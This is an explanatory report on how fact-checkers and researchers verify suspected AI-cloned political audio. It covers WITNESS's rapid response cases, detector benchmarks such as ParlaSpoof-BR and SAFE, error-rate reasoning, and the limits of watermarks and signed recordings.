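Analysts should start with the earliest copy they can find, since each later copy may have lost evidence, but early copies are often hard to get. Journalists asked WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force to check an alleged WhatsApp conversation in which Bolivia's former president Evo Morales planned to disrupt the 2025 elections. Wojciak and anlen report that the journalists sent a recording of the leak playing on another device. The analysts had to look for artifacts in audio that had already passed through a loudspeaker and a second microphone.

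Investigators also try to trace who posted the recording first. GIJN recommends checking metadata and website ownership records, and Adebajo told Dubawa to look for a closed circle of accounts that regularly share propaganda. A suspicious source is a reason to doubt a clip but does not prove the voice is fake, since propagandists can also obtain genuine leaks.

Analysts run several detectors because one may fail where another succeeds. Dubawa tried three tools during Ghana's 2024 election and found their results too inconsistent to rely on. Adebajo suggests first testing each tool on one file known to be real and another known to be AI-made. Language can also be a barrier. According to anlen, some tools could not analyse a recording circulated in Cambodia, in which a former prime minister supposedly ordered an assassination, because they did not support Khmer. Noise and heavy compression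 made the recording even harder for the models to analyse.

Voice comparison checks the disputed recording against authentic samples of the person named to test whether that person is the speaker, while a detector looks for signs of synthesis. In a case from Georgia, a leaked call seemed to show a senior cleric, Archimandrite Dorote Yurashvili, withdrawing his support for protesters. Fact-checkers asked the Force whether AI had made the recording and whether the voice was really his.

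Comparison is harder when few recordings of the speaker exist. Politicians usually have hours of speech online, but the Force had trouble with a case about a local journalist in Venezuela because there was little public material to compare. Even a politician's speeches may be a poor match for a tense private call. Chioma Iruke of the Centre for Democracy and Development told Dubawa that learning how someone speaks, including under stress, can take a week and sometimes months.

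One team went further with a recording in which the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure supposedly discussed his influence over the country's media. They cloned Claure's voice and compared the clone with the disputed recording. This gave them an example of a fake of his voice, so they did not have to rely only on detectors trained on other voices. The method needs specialist skills and good samples, and it may miss a fake made with different software that left different traces. Wojciak and anlen do not report what the team concluded about the recording.

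Native speakers can catch mistakes that software misses. The Ukrainian organisation StopFake played a crude fake of Biden to several Americans, who immediately noticed that the "i" in "patriot" was wrong. A native Spanish-speaking linguist examined the speech rhythms and grammar in a supposed recording of Morales, possibly the same WhatsApp call, and helped the Force confirm that it was authentic. When the Force's experts did not know the language, they had to rely on the tools' scores and could not tell whether a result was a false alarm.

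Finally, the experts weigh the technical results against the context and say how confident they are. In one case, human reviewers realised that their own detector had wrongly labelled a recording of Ghana's president as fake. anlen and Wojciak want tools to explain such results instead of giving only a score, which fact-checkers often find hard to interpret. An explanation takes longer to write than "real" or "fake", but an editor deciding whether to publish needs to know why the experts are unsure.

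### How long this takes

WITNESS promises "timely" analysis on its network's web page, *Deepfake Rapid Response Force*, but gives no number of hours or days. A case from Bolivia, shortly before the first round of the presidential election on 17 August 2025, gives a rough idea of how long an outside examination can take. In the disputed recording, Luis Fernando Camacho, governor of Santa Cruz, seemed to criticise the campaign of his ally Samuel Doria Medina. Camacho had called it false by 11 August, according to El Día's *Filtración de presunto audio sacude la recta final de la campaña electoral* (2025). The fact-checking site Bolivia Verifica published the findings of two international teams on 14 August, according to Ground News' *Camacho's Audio Criticizing Doria Medina Has No Traces of Ai* (2025).

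The Bolivian examination took at least three days. The Slovak vote-rigging clip appeared less than 48 hours before the polls opened, so an examination that long would have ended the day after the vote. AFP needed only about six hours, but it relied on listening and outside opinions. A newsroom with native speakers can often say quickly that a clip is probably fake, but laboratory evidence strong enough to convince people who want to believe the clip may arrive too late.

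Limited staff can add to the delay. WITNESS told GIJN in 2024 that the Force had 15 teams with about 40 experts, who had to cover video and images as well as audio worldwide. WITNESS has since launched a regional version in Brazil, but it announced the launch on 24 September 2026, ten days before the vote there, according to its *Reality Check* news page. When fact-checkers cannot get an answer in time, they may publish nothing. Elizabeth Ogunbamowo of Dubawa said she had dropped some audio claims during Nigeria's 2023 election because she could not be sure of them.

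### When experts find no trace of AI

The two teams that examined the Camacho recording found no sign of AI but did find possible editing cuts. This left the main question open, because an editor can change a speaker's meaning by joining genuine sentences from a long conversation, without synthesising any speech. A human impersonator also leaves no trace of AI, so the fact-checkers in the Georgian case needed to know who was speaking.

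Even if a recording must be either genuine or a clone, a negative test result may be weak evidence that it is genuine. Suppose compression hides the artifacts in half of all cloned recordings, and a detector never flags a genuine one. If a recording was equally likely to be genuine or cloned before the test, a negative result still leaves a one in three chance that it is cloned. To reach a firmer conclusion, analysts need positive evidence of authenticity, such as a matching voice, an original file or a witness to the conversation.

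The Force often has to look for such evidence because, according to WITNESS, about a third of the cases it receives involve genuine material that politicians or confused members of the public have called AI. Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025) report that after Ghana's vice-presidential candidate disowned his speech, two teams scanned the footage with detectors and found no tampering. The crowd and the camera angles supported that finding. Analysts who get the same result for a private phone call have no such visual evidence to support it.

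Proving that a voice is real may not settle what a clip means. In May 2026, Bolivia's vice-minister for police, Hernán Paredes, presented a recording of Evo Morales as new. Ground News' *Government Presents as Recent an Audio by Evo Morales* summarises Bolivia Verifica's finding that the clip was made of rearranged pieces of an authentic recording broadcast in June 2025. Even a perfect AI detector would have passed it, because the voice was real. Bolivia Verifica exposed the clip by matching its words and sounds to the older recording, a method that works only if the original is public.

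### Is video becoming just as hard?

WITNESS's argument that audio is the hardest medium rests partly on a contrast with video, and that contrast has weakened. Shirin Anlen told GIJN in 2024 that analysts often need to know how a person talks to detect a fake voice, whereas a fake video might show a glitch in the face. She also said the field was less prepared for audio. But newer video generators leave fewer visible glitches, so the picture may help viewers less today than it helped Groh and colleagues' participants, who watched fakes made with older lip-syncing methods.

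Video detectors fail for many of the same reasons as audio detectors. The Force could not reach a conclusion about a clip of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture because the clip's resolution was too low. A video of an Israeli strike in Tehran reached the experts as a recording of security footage playing on a monitor, much like the re-recorded Morales call. Many video detectors also look for faults in faces, so they are of little use on footage of explosions or fires.

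The claim that audio is the hardest medium to verify rests on the judgement of experienced analysts, not on WITNESS's statistics. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* (2025) reports that audio made up 64 percent of the cases the Force had analysed, and that advanced tools failed to give a reliable result in 36 percent of all cases, but it does not break down the failures by medium.

If a video shows a candidate speaking at a rally, reporters can ask people who were there and look for other recordings, and these checks will still work as video generators improve. They have far fewer ways to check a supposed phone call. But a forger can make a video almost as hard to verify by setting it in a private room with nobody else present.

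## How well does detection software do on political recordings?

Detectors do very well on the recordings that researchers have long used to develop them, but much worse on political speech. AASIST, a widely used detector, has an error rate below one percent on a standard test from 2019, but it did no better than chance on speeches from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies.

### From a waveform to a verdict

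A sound file stores a waveform, a series of numbers that track air pressure thousands of times a second. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri, 2025) describes how a modern detector turns these numbers into a score. The software evens out the volume, filters out some frequencies and cuts the recording into pieces a few seconds long. A large model trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech converts each piece into features, which are numbers describing the sound from moment to moment. The model learned these features from data, so they may not match anything a person would listen for. The software then averages the features over time, and a small classifier trained on labelled examples of real and cloned speech turns the average into a score.

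A detector flags a clip as synthetic when its score passes a threshold that somebody has set. Suppose a detector scores 100 genuine clips and 100 cloned ones on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores for clips more likely to be synthetic. With the threshold at 50, it flags 20 of the genuine clips and misses 5 of the clones. Its false positive rate, the share of genuine recordings it wrongly calls synthetic, is 20 percent. With the threshold at 70, it flags 10 genuine clips and misses 10 clones. Both error rates are now 10 percent, and this shared rate is the detector's equal error rate (EER). Guessing would give an EER of 50 percent.

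The EER makes detectors easy to compare, but it makes them look more accurate than they are in practice. Researchers find the threshold that balances the two kinds of error after the test, when they know the right answers, whereas a fact-checker needs a threshold beforehand. Schäfer and Steinebach (2026), in *Reality Check*, measured the difference on celebrity clips from social media, using the F1 score, which combines both kinds of error and is 100 percent for a perfect detector. One detector scored 91 percent with the threshold chosen after the test, but 65 percent when they called a clip fake if the software rated it more likely fake than real.

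### A test on Brazilian deputies

In *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences*, Gris, Casanova and colleagues (2026) built a test set called ParlaSpoof-BR before Brazil's October election. They took 2,000 genuine clips from the Chamber of Deputies' official sound archive, 50 from each of 40 speakers. Half the speakers were men and half were women, and all five regions of the country were represented.

The core test uses these clips and 36,000 fakes. Five text-to-speech systems made 10,000 of the fakes and five voice-conversion systems made another 10,000, all of which put one speaker's words in another's voice. The other 16,000 are partial edits, genuine clips in which software regenerated some of the words.

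The team tested three detectors. AASIST is an established baseline trained on ASVspoof 2019, a research dataset whose fakes were made with software from 2018 or earlier. AASIST-L is a smaller version of AASIST. DF-Arena-1B is a far larger model trained on deepfakes in many languages.

| Detector | EER on ASVspoof 2019 | EER on ParlaSpoof-BR | Genuine clips flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
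| AASIST | 0.83% | 49.62% | 90.04% | 9.29% |
| AASIST-L | 0.99% | 53.95% | 94.52% | 4.52% |
| DF-Arena-1B | 1.14% | 33.83% | 42.01% | 25.43% |

The two AASIST versions missed few fakes only because they called almost everything fake. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, because 95 percent of the core clips were fake, so a program that called every clip fake would have been right 95 percent of the time. AASIST-L was right 91 percent of the time and DF-Arena-1B 74 percent.

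DF-Arena-1B's results depended mostly on which software had made the fake. It caught nearly all the voice-conversion clips and every clip from three of the text-to-speech systems, but missed 39 percent of the clips from a fourth system and 52 percent from a fifth. The speaker's gender and region made a difference of less than three percentage points. Gris and colleagues could not tell how much of the error came from Portuguese and how much from the particular generators.

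Partial edits were harder to catch. When software had regenerated a quarter of the words in a clip without changing the wording, DF-Arena-1B caught 26 percent of the fakes. It caught 44 percent when half the words were synthetic and 72 percent when three quarters were. This is partly because it analyses only the first four seconds of a recording. The fake video of Muhammad Basharat Raja in Pakistan began with almost two and a half minutes of genuine footage, so DF-Arena-1B would have analysed only his real voice.

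Gris and colleagues therefore also ran the detector over whole clips in overlapping pieces, and its catch rates rose to 76, 98 and nearly 100 percent. This barely helped with the edits that would matter most in politics, which were minimal changes, chosen using a language model, that reversed or distorted the meaning, such as turning "approved" into "rejected". DF-Arena-1B caught 9 percent of these edits with its normal procedure and 16 percent when it scanned the whole clip.

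Background chatter and file processing caused further errors. At the highest noise level, DF-Arena-1B missed 22 percent of the fakes it had previously caught. Whether a genuine recording passed could also depend on its file format. The detector flagged 95 percent of genuine recordings as fake after conversion to OGG, but only 19 percent after conversion to MP3. The MP3 figure is lower than the 42 percent in the core test, but the two are not strictly comparable because the compressed sample included recordings that had already been through clean-up software.

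After one program removed noise from the genuine recordings, DF-Arena-1B flagged 99 percent of them as fake. A newsroom that cleaned up a muffled leak before testing it could therefore make a real recording look fake.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose fact-checkers run DF-Arena-1B on 100 suspect clips, 50 of them fake. At the rates from the core test, it flags about 37 of the fakes and 21 of the genuine clips, so 64 percent of the flagged clips are fake. It misses 13 fakes, which make up nearly a third of the clips it does not flag. If only 10 of the 100 clips are fake, it flags about 7 of them along with 38 genuine ones, so only about one flag in six is correct.

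Just before a vote, nobody knows what share of suspect clips are fake, and people arguing over a single recording start from opposite assumptions. A flag from DF-Arena-1B multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by about 1.8. A politician's opponent who thought there was a 10 percent chance of forgery should raise that to about 16 percent, and a supporter who thought it was 90 percent should go up to 94, which leaves them almost as far apart as before. A genuine recording has a 42 percent chance of being flagged, and the politician could then use the flag as a technical-looking excuse.

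A second detector helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. Two detectors trained on similar data may both misclassify the same compressed file, and their agreement would then look like stronger evidence than it is.

If a more accurate detector wrongly flagged one percent of genuine clips and missed one percent of fakes, more than nine in ten of its flags would be correct even when only 10 of the 100 clips were fake.

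### Commercial detectors

Several commercial detectors already achieve about this accuracy on short English clips. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports the October 2026 results of a leaderboard run by Podonos, which tested 28 systems on 4,524 clips, half of them fake. Only Podonos holds the correct labels. Two detectors from Neural Defend, where Selvarajan, Verma and Singh work, each made three errors. Three other systems also classified more than 99 percent of the clips correctly.

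Commercial detectors can still be inaccurate. One company's product wrongly flagged 54 percent of the genuine clips it accepted for analysis, and another's missed 31 percent of the fakes. Free detectors did worst, with nine of the eleven downloadable systems scoring between 48 and 63 percent, not far from chance.

The Podonos clips last less than five seconds on average, and the genuine ones come from public speech collections that vendors may also have used to train their detectors. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* acknowledges that the test covers only English and will need updating as new generators appear. Podonos has also released versions of the clips that imitate telephone sound, but had published no results for them by the October release, so the leaderboard does not yet show how the best products handle a leaked phone call. Gris and colleagues did not test those products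 on the Brazilian deputies' voices either, and the products might have done much better than DF-Arena-1B.

Journalists have had mixed results with detection tools. In August 2025, staff at the broadcaster DW tested three of them for *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test*, using ten clips in several languages, some of which mixed real and synthetic speech. The company Hiya's tool got four right and three wrong, and was inconclusive on three. Deepfake Total, from a German research institute, got seven right and one wrong. The third, DeepFake-O-Meter, runs six audio models, which sometimes gave the same clip scores as far apart as 0.1 and 99 percent.

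A year later, Hiya's entry on the Podonos leaderboard correctly classified 99 percent of the clips it accepted. The product may have improved, and DW's ten clips are too few to measure anything precisely, but they were more like the material that reaches a newsroom.

### Why accuracy falls outside the laboratory

*Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) reports how detection accuracy fell as fakes were processed and then disguised. Twelve teams entered the first round without access to the test recordings, which came from 21 genuine sources and 13 generators. The organisers ranked them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine recordings passed. The best team scored 87 percent on untouched fakes and 80 percent after ordinary processing such as compression. When the organisers disguised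 the fakes, it scored 66 percent and caught only 39 percent of them. The organisers left the genuine recordings unprocessed throughout, so SAFE does not measure whether compression causes false alarms, as it did in the Brazilian test.

Unfamiliar generators account for some of the errors. The winning team scored 97 percent on clips from ElevenLabs, whose software had been available for some time, but about 70 percent on clips from two newer systems. Unfamiliar languages matter too. The team's worst result on genuine audio, 62 percent, was for Arabic speech. In *AUDDT*, Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 datasets and found that English dominates them. Gris and colleagues cite an earlier test on Portuguese audiobooks in which detectors trained on English had EERs between 31 and 63 percent.

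Teams in SAFE also improved their detectors by submitting repeatedly and seeing how each version scored. The winning team's first entry scored 52 percent, barely above chance, and no team started above 65 percent. A fact-checker with one disputed recording can't tune a detector this way because they don't know the right answer.

Detectors also pick up incidental differences between the real and fake clips in their training data. Lopez and colleagues note that early detectors relied on the length of silences and on high-frequency sound, neither of which has much to do with whether a voice is human. Newer detectors rely more on the main frequencies of speech. But in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026), Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues found that three detectors with similar accuracy depended on quite different cues, including parts of the recording where nobody was speaking.

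A cue that works in one dataset can cause false alarms in another. One of Lopez and colleagues' models recognised the fakes in a newer dataset almost perfectly but wrongly flagged many of the genuine recordings, some of which were heavily compressed. Zhu and colleagues warn that a detector may also mistake a video call's noise reduction for manipulation.

The right threshold also changes between datasets. In *ICLAD*, Chou, Zhu and Koppisetti (2026) plotted one detector's scores and found that real and fake clips were well separated on studio data but overlapped on recordings from the internet, so a threshold chosen for one dataset could fail on another. Schäfer and Steinebach found an extreme case in a set of mostly Instagram clips, where three detectors classified every recording as genuine at the 50 percent cut-off when they analysed whole recordings. One was a version of AASIST trained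 on newer data, the design that flagged nine in ten genuine clips from Brazil as fake. Even with the threshold chosen afterwards, the lowest EER on whole recordings from this set was 38 percent.

### Can better training data fix it?

The most encouraging evidence comes from research on fraud. In *Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud*, Gajewska, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz (2026) collected 352 verified scam videos with manipulated speech, mostly from fraudulent online advertisements, and 590 genuine clips. Detectors trained on standard datasets did poorly on these recordings. Adding real scam recordings to the training data helped a great deal, much more than adding artificial noise and compression. No speaker appeared in both the training and test recordings, so the detectors had not simply memorised the voices.

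*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that adding data can never fully close the gap, because the differences between real and synthetic speech vary from one setting to another and new settings keep appearing. The two positions are compatible. Scam advertisements resemble one another and arrive in large numbers, so a detector can learn from earlier examples. A forged phone call two days before an election may be the first of its kind in that language, made with software released the month before.

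Researchers are slowly building more realistic tests. For *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), 80 people role-played honest and fraudulent calls to a call centre, using ten text-to-speech systems and at least 16 types of phone. In *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025), Roca, Postiglione and colleagues combined clips from 40 generation methods with real cases from WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. They kept cases that the experts could not resolve, which most test sets leave out.

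Chou and colleagues tried an approach that needs no retraining. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that can process sound, ten labelled examples and asked it to judge a new clip and give reasons. On fakes that had circulated in 2024, it was 55 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for a conventional detector. Much newer models are now available and may do better. The written reasons would suit fact-checkers who want more than a score, but these reasons can mislead. In one case, the model judged a fake to be real because the clip contained a well-timed breath.

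### Company classifiers and watermarks

A cloning company has an advantage over other investigators because it can study its own output or mark it, and ElevenLabs does both. Its AI Speech Classifier detects only ElevenLabs speech, which suits a case like the New Hampshire robocall, made with the company's software. ElevenLabs' *AI speech classifier* reports 99 percent precision and 80 percent recall on the company's files, meaning that 99 percent of the clips the tool attributes to ElevenLabs came from there, and that it recognises 80 percent of the clips that did. But ElevenLabs now calls it a legacy tool that works only on speech from its older text-to-speech models.

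In 2026 ElevenLabs began adding a watermark called SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, to audio it generates. SynthID hides an inaudible pattern in the audio that a matching tool is designed to detect. Fletcher says in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that the pattern survives trimming, compression and changes of speed, and that nobody can copy it onto audio that ElevenLabs did not generate. These are the company's own findings. If they hold up, finding the mark in a leaked call would be close to proof that at least part of it was synthetic, and much stronger evidence than an ordinary detector's score.

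Failing to find a watermark would be little evidence that a recording is genuine. ElevenLabs began by watermarking text-to-speech audio from free users and is extending the watermark in phases. ElevenLabs' *Audio Detector* help page says that the tool finds only the company's own watermarks and that no other platform can read them. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a separate check, available in Gemini, Search and Chrome, for content made with Google's AI. Google had watermarked more than 10 billion pieces of content of all kinds by May 2025, according to PPC Land, but a fact-checker still has to try each company's tool in turn. A clip may also have been made with software that adds no watermark, or before the watermark existed, as the Slovak recordings were.

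Companies can also refuse to make the clone. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes a filter meant to block the voices of candidates and officials, and a system that traces audio to the account that generated it. Tracing could reveal who made a clip, which no analysis of the sound can do. In Brazil, the company pledged to train members of Comprova, a coalition of 42 media organisations, to use its classifier and other detection tools.

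### Signed recordings

A signed record is meant to show where a file came from. The device or publisher attaches a cryptographic signature, which becomes invalid if the file is later changed. C2PA is a technical standard for such records. ElevenLabs lists C2PA credentials among its tools, but uses them to label synthetic audio, and Fletcher acknowledges that files can lose them. Authenticating a genuine phone call this way would require the phone or recording app to sign the audio when the call was recorded, and the fact-checkers who examined the Slovak and Pakistani clips reported no such signature.

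If a leaker had a signed original and released it, analysts could rule out later editing, including cuts like those suspected in the Camacho recording from Bolivia. They would still need to establish that the device recorded a real person's voice. A leaker may also be reluctant to hand over a file that could identify the phone.

Signing recordings is least useful to someone falsely accused of a private conversation. Michal Šimečka could have signed the recording of every speech he gave in 2023, and he would still have had no genuine recording to compare with the vote-rigging clip, because the conversation never took place.
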